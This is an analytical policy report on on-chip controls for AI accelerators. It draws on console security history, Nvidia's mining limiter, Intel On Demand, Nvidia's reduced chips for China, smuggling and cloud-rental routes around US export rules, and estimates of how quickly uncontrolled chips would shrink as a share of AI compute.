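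Nobody has counted the hours that skilled people spent attacking each console, so we can't be sure why the Xbox One lasted so long. Most likely, good design made it hard to break, and few people had enough motive to put in the work. The 12 years it lasted at the boot level are therefore not a measure of how long the same design would withstand a determined attacker.

Chip designers could copy the Xbox One's defences for an AI chip, but attackers would have more reason to break them. A target of $600 is about 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip. A buyer with thousands of chips could also spread the cost of a laboratory across all of them, and Microsoft chose not to defend against that kind of attacker. Developer mode satisfied hobbyists because Microsoft could safely allow what they wanted. AI chips have no obvious equivalent, because a smuggler wants the use that the control exists to prevent.

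### Updates and online bans

After a break, a console maker can still repair software flaws, but it has to give owners a reason to install the update. For example, the PlayStation 5 break that TechSpot reported in September stopped working at software version 13.60. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) describes reports that hackers had also cracked the later version 14.10. Sony released 14.20 on 21 October, and within hours someone had partly broken it, without gaining control of the whole system.

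Sony issued three more updates by 3 December. It released one on 18 November, just before *Grand Theft Auto 6*, and told players they would need it to play the game (VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026)). An owner who wanted to keep an old, breakable version therefore had to give up the year's biggest release. The working breaks reportedly apply only to older software. A hacker who had earned $50,000 by reporting a flaw to Sony was still advising people not to update, which suggests that more breaks may follow.

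Nintendo fixed the Switch 2 more quietly. The break of 22 October 2026 required a particular program from Nintendo's online shop, and the program soon disappeared from sale. An update on 10 November closed the flaw. Even before the update, the break lasted only until the owner switched the console off.

Online bans work on owners who refuse to update, or whose machines no update can fix. Prado notes that people who break into a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's online network, and argues that for those who like playing online, this outweighs any benefit. Switch owners caught cheating faced a similar penalty, according to a 2018 news report reposted by the security company Virsec. The largest well-known case came in November 2009, when Microsoft cut off Xbox 360 owners with modified consoles. Press estimates ranged from 600,000 to a million people. Microsoft said only that they were a small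 percentage of its 20 million members.

A ban limits the damage from a broken console by keeping cheats away from other players and by giving anyone with an account, friends and purchases to lose a reason not to break theirs. It doesn't repair the console or recover the pirated games. Someone who only plays alone has much less to lose, and some people keep one console for online play and another for everything else. It's hard to measure how many owners the threat of a ban deters, because companies rarely publish figures and people who decide not to modify a console leave no record of that decision.

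Bans, like the TPM checks in online games, would work on AI chips only where the owner needs something from the maker, such as technical support, replacement parts or new software. Those matter to a large data centre, especially when hardware fails, but an owner who bought from a smuggler would have expected to do without them.

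## What happened when chipmakers limited what their own processors could do?

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed in less than a month on the first graphics card that had it, and after about 14 months miners could remove it completely from some models. Two other kinds of limit held up better. Nobody is widely known to have broken the locks on Intel's pay-to-unlock server processors, or to have restored full speed to the slower AI chips that Nvidia made for China. But Intel apparently gave up on its locks within three years, and the US government twice decided that Nvidia's slower chips were still too good to export freely.

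Chipmakers limited how fast their processors worked or which features were switched on, so these limits are closer to an operating licence than console makers' restrictions, which mainly control which programs an owner can run.

| Limit | Where it was set | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limit, first RTX 3060 cards | Chip, firmware and driver | Less than a month | Nvidia released a driver without the full limit |
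| Mining limit, cards made from May 2021 | Chip, firmware and driver | About three months in full, a year in part | Mining software, then the end of Ethereum mining |
| Intel On Demand | Licence stored on the processor | No known break in almost three years | Intel apparently dropped it |
| A800 and H800 | At manufacture | No known break | New export rule after 11 and 7 months |
| H20 | At manufacture | No known break | Licence requirement after a little over a year |

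### The mining limit

In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum wanted them too. Miners earned Ethereum by running repetitive calculations, and their income depended on each card's hash rate, the number of these calculations it could do per second.

Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the RTX 3060, due on 25 February 2021, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards that could not drive a display. The limit therefore not only helped gamers but also helped Nvidia sell them and miners different products.

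AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted trouble for the mining limit because it seemed to depend on the driver, the software through which a computer uses the card. Miners would need to alter only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the chip, firmware and driver checked one another in a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

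Then, in March, Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the complete limit. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* why the company couldn't undo the mistake. The cards accepted only software that Nvidia had signed, but Nvidia had signed this driver, which had no expiry date. By the time Nvidia withdrew it, too many people had copies. The damage was only partial because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks still worked.

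The fix helped only with new cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that Nvidia released another driver in late April and that RTX 3060s shipping from mid-May would not work with older drivers. Nvidia didn't label the revised cards differently, so buyers couldn't tell from the box which version it contained.

Nvidia also extended the limit to three faster models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. Wuebbling writes in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit applied only to newly made cards, which would ship from late May with a "Lite Hash Rate" label. The RTX 3080 had been on sale since September 2020, so miners could still look for unrestricted second-hand cards from the previous eight months.

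By August 2021, mining software could reach 70% of full speed on Nvidia's restricted cards (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a complete unlock for some cards (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022)). Independent testers measured 117 million hashes per second on an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85–88 million before (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Anyone could download the software, but it didn't support two of the restricted models, and some RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement.

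Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, judged later that month that miners had partly or fully defeated all three versions of the limit. Nvidia tried to restore the limit with another driver, which miners had little reason to install. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* called the fix "not foolproof".

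On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that didn't need mining. About a month later Nvidia released a driver that removed the mining limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change by mining a related currency, but the card was still far from profitable at the higher speed.

### How much was it worth to remove?

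Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn around $5 a day in profit. Halving the hash rate halved the card's income, so the limit cost a miner roughly:

$5 ÷ 2 = $2.50 per card per day

This rough figure ignores electricity, which a miner still paid for at the lower speed, although a restricted card probably used less. For someone with 1,000 cards, removing the limit was worth about $2,500 a day, or $900,000 a year if prices held.

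Breaking a limit on an AI chip would bring a much larger reward. Suppose an H100 earns $2 an hour, or $48 a day. An operating licence that cut it to 1% of its performance, as in the RAND design, would cost the owner about $47.50 a day, 19 times as much as the mining limit cost per card. An owner of 10,000 chips would lose $475,000 a day. But a licence might be far harder to break than the mining limit, so we can't use this ratio to estimate how long breaking one would take.

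Miners could also avoid the limit without breaking it. The limit targeted Ethereum and a few similar currencies, and limited cards could mine some others at full speed. Some miners bought cards that had no limit. These alternatives made the limit less effective, but they also gave miners less reason to break it.

The limit probably put off some miners. Between August 2021 and May 2022, many restricted cards still lost about 30% of their Ethereum mining speed, including in November 2021, when Ethereum's price was at its highest for that period. It's hard to say how many more cards reached gamers as a result, because demand from gamers was also high and card prices fell in 2022 along with mining profits.

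### Paying to unlock an Intel processor

Intel sold some server processors with features switched off and charged customers to switch them on. It unveiled the technology in 2021 and launched it commercially in January 2023 as Intel On Demand. According to HPCwire (2023), 36 of the 52 server processors that Intel announced that month supported it. The optional features included accelerators for databases, networking and encryption, and SGX, Intel's secure enclave.

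Intel's customers could buy a one-time licence that switched a feature on permanently, or pay for metered use. Lenovo, one of the server makers that took part, could activate a feature in the factory. To add a feature later, a customer received a code by email, exchanged it on a website for an activation key, and used the key to unlock the server, according to Lenovo's instructions.

This is why advocates of operating licences like the example of Intel On Demand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a precedent for limiting how much AI computation a chip may do. Ansari, relaying RAND's comparison in April 2026, still described Intel On Demand as "commercially viable".

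By then Intel seems to have abandoned the scheme. In November 2025 the company archived the public project containing the supporting software and removed most of the documents from its website (Tom's Hardware, *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*). The newer Xeon 6 processors don't include the scheme (Killian, *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*). Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether it had ever taken off. Companies rarely drop a popular source of income, so it probably sold poorly, but we can't be sure without sales figures.

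Customers resented paying to use circuits that were already inside a processor they had bought. Intel should have expected this, because in 2010 it had charged $50 to unlock features on a cheap Pentium processor, and according to TechRadar, customers reacted with hostility and the scheme ended quickly. Intel's main rival, AMD, didn't charge server customers in this way, so unhappy buyers could switch to AMD. When the later scheme launched, an analyst told HPCwire that business customers would need several years to get used to the idea, but Intel ended the scheme in less than three years.

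Intel On Demand is still useful evidence that a large chipmaker can build licences and meters into ordinary server processors and ship them, but it is weak evidence that such a system would withstand attack. Intel hadn't published the fees at launch, but a customer who wanted an extra feature could buy it or choose another processor, so few people would have spent months breaking the lock. In 2026, Killian was still hoping that someone would find a way to unlock the chips once Intel stopped selling licences.

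That hope points to a problem governance licences would share, which is that owners can't get new licences if the issuer closes. An Intel customer would lose the chance to add a feature, but the owner of a chip with an expiring licence could lose the use of the whole chip. Designers would need to decide in advance who would take over issuing licences, or whether the chip would unlock itself.

### The slower chips for China

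Nvidia made its reduced AI chips to comply with US export rules, which set the limit but let the company decide how to meet it. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia needed to get below only one of the limits. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing speed but with the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it introduced the H800, which made the same change to the H100, whose link ran at 900 GB/s. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, which suggests it set the limit at the factory rather than in a driver.

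The A800 and H800 provide the best real-world evidence of how much built-in networking limits achieve. Their limits were cruder than the proposed ones, because they slowed links to every other chip rather than only links outside a permitted group. Ansari repeats an earlier paper's view that chips with built-in networking limits "do not exist today", which is true only of the proposed designs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reorganised the training software so that the chips spent less time waiting for data from one another. As far as outsiders know, they worked well within the hardware limit on the links between chips and did not tamper with it. This still required engineering effort, and the H800's full computing speed made up for much of the performance lost to the slower links.

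In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed threshold and adopted a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. The A800 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H800 scored over three times as much. The department also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their size, so that companies couldn't divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones to stay under the limit.

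Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the lower threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its size. Nvidia had cut computing speed to about 15% of the H100's, but it restored the 900 GB/s link, which the rule no longer counted, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 had at launch. The reduced computing speed made the H20 poor for training large models, but its memory made it good at running them, because memory speed often determines how fast a finished model produces text.

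In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer sell. The policy loosened in August, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high.

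The weakness in this case was the definition of a powerful chip. Each time, Nvidia reduced whatever the rule measured and kept as much as it could of everything else. This was legal, and unsurprising for a company with shareholders and a large Chinese market. If a government requires on-chip controls only above some threshold, such as a certain speed, it should expect some manufacturers to sell chips just below it.

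The clean technical record of the A800 and H800 also calls for some caution, because a buyer who needed full speed could look for smuggled, unrestricted chips instead. That may have been easier than trying to reverse a factory setting.

### Limits in silicon and limits in software

A limit fixed in the silicon is hard to remove but also hard to change. When the Commerce Department changed its thresholds, A800s already in Chinese data centres kept working as before, and Nvidia had to design a new product. By contrast, Nvidia changed its mining limit several times through downloads.

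Operating licences need some of that flexibility, because authorised users must be able to restore the chip's full speed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that some existing AI chips could support such licences within a year through a firmware update. Like the mining limit, this kind of design would be vulnerable to mistakes by the people who write and sign the software.

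The March 2021 accident shows how a chipmaker's own engineers can undermine a control. They need software that turns the control off for testing and repairs, and ordinary chips will accept it if it carries the usual signature. A manufacturer could sign test software with a separate key that chips sold to customers don't accept, or make the software expire after a few weeks. Either precaution would probably have contained Nvidia's mistake.

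Theft is another danger. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and threatened to release a way around the mining limit unless the company removed it (Sims, *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*). The group apparently never released one, but it did leak two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. Those certificates couldn't authorise GPU firmware. A stolen firmware key could do far more damage to a control on AI chips, because an attacker could use it to sign firmware that lacks the control.

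None of the documented failures required anyone to take a chip apart. Nvidia's mining limit failed first because of the company's own mistake and then because of other people's software. Intel dropped its scheme, apparently for commercial reasons, and Nvidia switched off the mining limit when it no longer had a use for it. Nvidia delivered that change in an ordinary driver update. A chipmaker could remove a location check from AI chips just as easily unless a law or contract required it to keep the check running.

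## By which routes are AI chip controls likely to be circumvented?

In the publicly known cases so far, Chinese companies have got around US chip rules without breaking any chip's security. They have bought smuggled chips through intermediaries, rented chips in foreign data centres from cloud companies, and bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just outside the rules. If on-chip controls make those routes harder, the history of game consoles and secure enclaves suggests that buyers will next try to exploit software flaws, and will attack the hardware physically where that fails.

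The table ranks seven routes by how often they appear in the records of AI chips and older hardware. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because a smuggled shipment, a rental contract and a software flaw aren't comparable units.

| Rank | Route | How often | Access needed | What one success opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diversion and resale | More than ten known AI chip schemes | A front company or a willing reseller | One order, from a few chips to tens of thousands |
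| 2 | Hardware the rule doesn't cover | Nvidia's reduced chips for China; graphics cards older than the mining limit | A purchase | A whole product line, until the rule changes |
| 3 | Renting compute abroad | Common, and mostly legal until November 2026 | An account with a cloud company | As many chips as the company will rent out |
| 4 | Exemptions and optional settings | Export licences for the H200; security features that owners leave off | Permission, or none at all | Every chip or buyer in the exempt class |
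| 5 | Software flaws | First breaks of eight of the ten consoles; the early failures of Intel's SGX | The ability to run code on the device or connect to it | Every unit with the same flaw |
| 6 | Physical attack | First breaks of the other two consoles; the server enclave attacks of 2025 and 2026 | The device itself, and skill | Usually one unit |
| 7 | Leaked keys and insiders | A few cases, including Sony's signing key and Nvidia's accidental driver | A secret or signature from inside the manufacturer | Every unit that trusts the key |

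The last three routes have no well-known cases involving AI chips and export rules. That isn't reassuring, because an H100 computes as fast in Shenzhen as in Texas, so smugglers have had nothing on the chip to break.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't say who made it. It probably comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number at 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a similar figure of 452,000, but that counts H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) rather than chips.

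Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted allegations that might be false, and scaled up the total to account for undetected schemes, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For resale, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

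Much of the uncertainty comes from the schemes that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have detected 25% of diverted compute, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators had correctly identified 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be:

at 80% detection: 100,000 ÷ 0.8 = 125,000

at 10% detection: 100,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000,000

The 25% figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Epoch AI also averaged the estimates from its two methods, which makes the combined range narrower than either method's own range. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated, but both methods rely on some of the same press investigations. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

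A newer figure is near the top of that range. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is about 1.1 million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, which is reasonable for an H100 with its share of server and cooling power. The real number could be much lower because newer chips use more power. The figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's estimate ends.

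### The known cases

Two alleged schemes account for most of the compute that investigators have identified. US prosecutors have charged several people at Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, but Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips arrived there.

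The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press figures quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89%) in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases.

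The remaining cases are much smaller. One, which ended in a plea deal, involved Hao Global and 1,776 H100s. Outside China, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AI Frontiers.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report from the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, used government, trade and company records to identify three pathways into China:

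- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.
- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership imported chips into Southeast Asia. The example is again Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

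The first two pathways total $15.1 million, about 0.6% of the amount in the Supermicro case. Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so the totals are almost certainly too low. Epoch AI separately found a gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records consistent with about $3 billion of chips. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, so this is weaker evidence than an indictment, but the amount is similar to the largest alleged schemes.

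Diversion is easy partly because Nvidia often doesn't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives a smuggler another opportunity to divert it. Selling restricted chips inside China isn't illegal, and it pays well. In one case on Epoch AI's list, 4,800 chips originally priced at $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of about $10,400 per chip. In another, the premium was about $26,500 per chip.

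A site visit doesn't necessarily stop a sale. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Location checks are meant to catch this kind of diversion. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The amount of smuggling is also in dispute. Senators pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December about how many chips had reached China, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, examines the questions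 he left unanswered.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can rent restricted chips abroad instead of importing them. In June 2025 the technology site Wccftech reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives into Malaysia to train AI models on rented Nvidia chips. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats this as a breach of export controls. But Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud compute abroad, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or had a prohibited purpose. If Epoch AI is right, renting was mostly a legal way around the rules, and location checks could not have detected it.

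The US closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

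BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure that it uses for individual chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Renting a cluster as large as DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would now need a licence, but smaller rentals would not. To stop customers from dividing a large rental into small ones, BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. Unconnected data centres count separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on how this aggregation works.

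The rule also depends on knowing who the customer is. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A cloud company could miss such ownership, and on-chip controls would not help because a chip cannot detect who owns the company using it.

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive. Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Before the rule, in July 2025, Malaysia began requiring exporters of such chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice (Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls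 AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025)).

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure suggests that renting was at least as important as smuggling, though some of the delays and cancellations may be ordinary caution. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China. They would need chips there, so closing the rental route could increase demand for smuggled ones.

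### Chips and buyers that the rules leave out

A gap in a rule can let a large amount of compute through legally. According to Epoch AI, China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia H20s before the US restricted them, equal in compute to about 220,000 H100s. That is a third of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025.

Exemptions can let through even more chips. After President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) judged that the sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's efforts to replace American chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile alone would nearly equal the median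 estimate for smuggling. The chips were held up because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Chinese companies can also use chips not designed by American companies, such as Huawei's. A control in Nvidia's firmware has no effect on those chips. The November rule makes it harder to have them made abroad, because it gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

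Owners can ignore optional controls, such as the H100's attestation features. Compulsory controls may still not cover some buyers. For example, the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not have applied to the two Chinese-owned companies in California while their chips stayed in the country.

### When one break opens every chip

Once a control blocks the easier routes, how far a break spreads depends on whether an attacker has to repeat it on every chip. The average cost is:

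cost per chip = one-off cost ÷ number of chips + cost repeated on each chip

Suppose one attacker spends $5 million finding a software flaw that then costs almost nothing to use. Another spends $500,000 developing a physical attack that takes $3,000 of skilled work per chip. The figures are invented, but they show why scale matters:

| Chips to open | Shared flaw, cost per chip | Repeated attack, cost per chip |
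|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $3,050 |

Physically attacking the chips costs less than exploiting a shared flaw for an owner with 100 chips, but much more for an owner with 10,000. If the first attacker publishes or sells the flaw, everyone else can avoid most of the $5 million cost. Many Wii owners unlocked their consoles this way, using a file on a memory card.

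A leaked signing key, like a flaw in shared firmware, can affect every chip that relies on it. Giving each chip its own identity key, as on the H100, limits the damage to one chip if an attacker extracts its key. Separate keys don't protect against a flaw in firmware that every chip runs.

Ansari argues that physical attacks on chips do not scale, because opening and altering thousands of them would be economically implausible even for a state. This argument is convincing for attacks that need a semiconductor laboratory, but too optimistic about cheaper ones. The most important server attack of 2025 needed less than $1,000 of equipment and perhaps 15 minutes per server. Grey-market buyers pay premiums of $10,000 or more per chip, so a few hundred dollars more for labour would hardly deter them.

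Some physical attacks on a single machine also compromise others. The researchers who broke Secret Network needed only one vulnerable server, because every machine on the network held the same master key. They used a software attack, but a physical attack on the same design would have exposed just as much. Designers of licences and meters should therefore assume that someone will eventually open a chip, and ensure that it holds no secret that works on another chip, as in Petrie's main off-switch design.

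### Do the older records apply to AI chips?

AI chips are easier to defend than consoles in several ways. There are far fewer of them, so a manufacturer or regulator could keep a record of each one. Most run in large facilities that need a lot of electricity, regular repairs and many staff, any of whom might report a violation. Their owners also want new software and replacement parts from Nvidia. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites shows how such a commercial relationship can reveal missing chips, even when nobody has broken a chip's security.

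However, a console owner rarely has more than a few hundred dollars to gain, while some AI chip owners have billions of dollars or the support of a government. AI chip breaks are also less likely to be made public. Hobbyists and academics publish many of their breaks, which is why the record for older hardware is so detailed and why manufacturers could repair so many of the flaws. Few hobbyists own an H100, and a smuggling company or intelligence service that found a way to disable a control would have good reason to keep it secret. There may be fewer breaks of AI chips, but a larger share would be secret, and Nvidia would be unable to repair the flaws behind them.

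For these reasons, the dates of console breaks are probably a poor guide to AI chips, while the pattern of routes is more useful. In both cases, people usually choose the cheapest route. Ansari helps to predict what that will be by dividing attackers into three tiers:

| Tier | Attacker | Likely attack on the hardware | What the control has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial companies avoiding fees or reports | Flaws in firmware or licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
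| 2 | Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips | The same, at a higher price |
| 3 | States with semiconductor laboratories | Compromise of the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the most serious threat from states, because someone who tampers with the design or manufacturing can put the same hidden weakness in a whole production run. China would find this difficult with Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in facilities that China doesn't control, but a treaty would also have to cover chips made in China.

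The tiers describe attacks on the hardware, so the smuggling cases don't fit them neatly. The alleged schemes involved a server maker's employees, resellers and cloud companies, most of whom would rank in the first tier for technical ability. Yet they may have moved more chips than a laboratory could open in years. A control designed to resist a state laboratory would still fail if a reseller could avoid it by giving a false address.

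Tier 2 attackers may be the most important test of on-chip controls against smuggling. A group in that tier could buy diverted chips, disable the control on each one and sell them at a premium. Location checks are particularly exposed because, as Tee and Happel warn, they rely on keys stored on the chip. Ansari thinks current techniques can, in principle, stop Tier 1 attackers, but a smuggler in that tier could move up to Tier 2 by paying for technical help.

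### AI tools and the search for flaws

AI tools helped people find far more software flaws in 2026. Whether this helps attackers or defenders depends mainly on whether the manufacturer can still change the code.

The manufacturer should have the advantage over attackers when firmware can be updated. Nvidia has the source code and can search it with the same tools attackers use, before outsiders see the finished product. When it finds a flaw, it can send one repair to every customer. An attacker needs a flaw that Nvidia has missed, and can no longer rely on it once Nvidia finds and repairs it.

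But the advantage depends on owners installing the repair, which the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to do. Attackers can also study each published repair to learn where to look in chips that haven't received it. Delays like those in the SGX fixes become more dangerous if an AI tool can use a repair to develop an attack within hours.

Boot ROMs are different because their code can't be changed after manufacture. Before then, the defender can use AI tools to search the small amount of code thoroughly and perhaps prove parts of it correct. Once the chip is made, only the attacker benefits as the tools improve. A boot ROM that passes every test in 2027 would have to withstand the tools of 2032 if the chip were still in use. The Xbox One's boot ROM withstood attacks for more than 12 years, but for most of that time attackers were working without AI.

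AI tools could also reduce the skill an attack requires. The person who broke the Switch 2 used a coding agent, though he was already a security researcher. If commercial companies can do with AI what once took a specialist team, some Tier 1 attackers will gain Tier 2 abilities, at least for software. Physical attacks should change more slowly, since someone still has to get the equipment and work on the chips by hand.

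## How quickly would older chips become a small part of AI compute?

If every new AI chip had a control from a certain date, chips without it would fall to about 12% of the world's AI compute after two years and 4% after three, at recent rates of growth. In the PC market, where the number of machines barely changes, older machines could take ten years to fall to 10% of the total. But most of the older AI chips would still be running after three years, and chips from makers outside the rule would keep the share without the control above zero.

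### How much AI compute is there?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, assuming chips take three months to get from the seller into a working data centre. The total had roughly tripled in a year.

Quarterly sales estimates from Epoch AI show who made the chips. They stop partway through the last quarter of 2025 and add up to 18.1 million H100-equivalents:

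| Maker and generation | Share of compute sold since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200 and the slower versions for China) | 26% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2% |
| Google TPU | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% |

These estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, where most ranges span a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable and the Amazon figures the least. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million from Nvidia's revenue.

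Growth has slowed since 2023, when the computing power sold per quarter was rising about sixfold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the rate since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that rate they would sell 33 million in 2026, bringing the running total to 53 million by the end of the year. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the total to 52 million. Both figures come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but not the data.

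### The legacy share

Suppose that every chip sold after a certain day has the control. Total compute grows by a factor g each year, and a fraction d of the old compute leaves service each year. After t years the old compute has shrunk to (1 − d)^t of its original amount, while the total has grown to g^t times the original. Dividing one by the other gives:

legacy share after t years = ((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

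With g = 2.5 and d = 0.1, older chips' share of AI compute is multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36 each year. It falls to 36% after one year, 13% after two and 5% after three.

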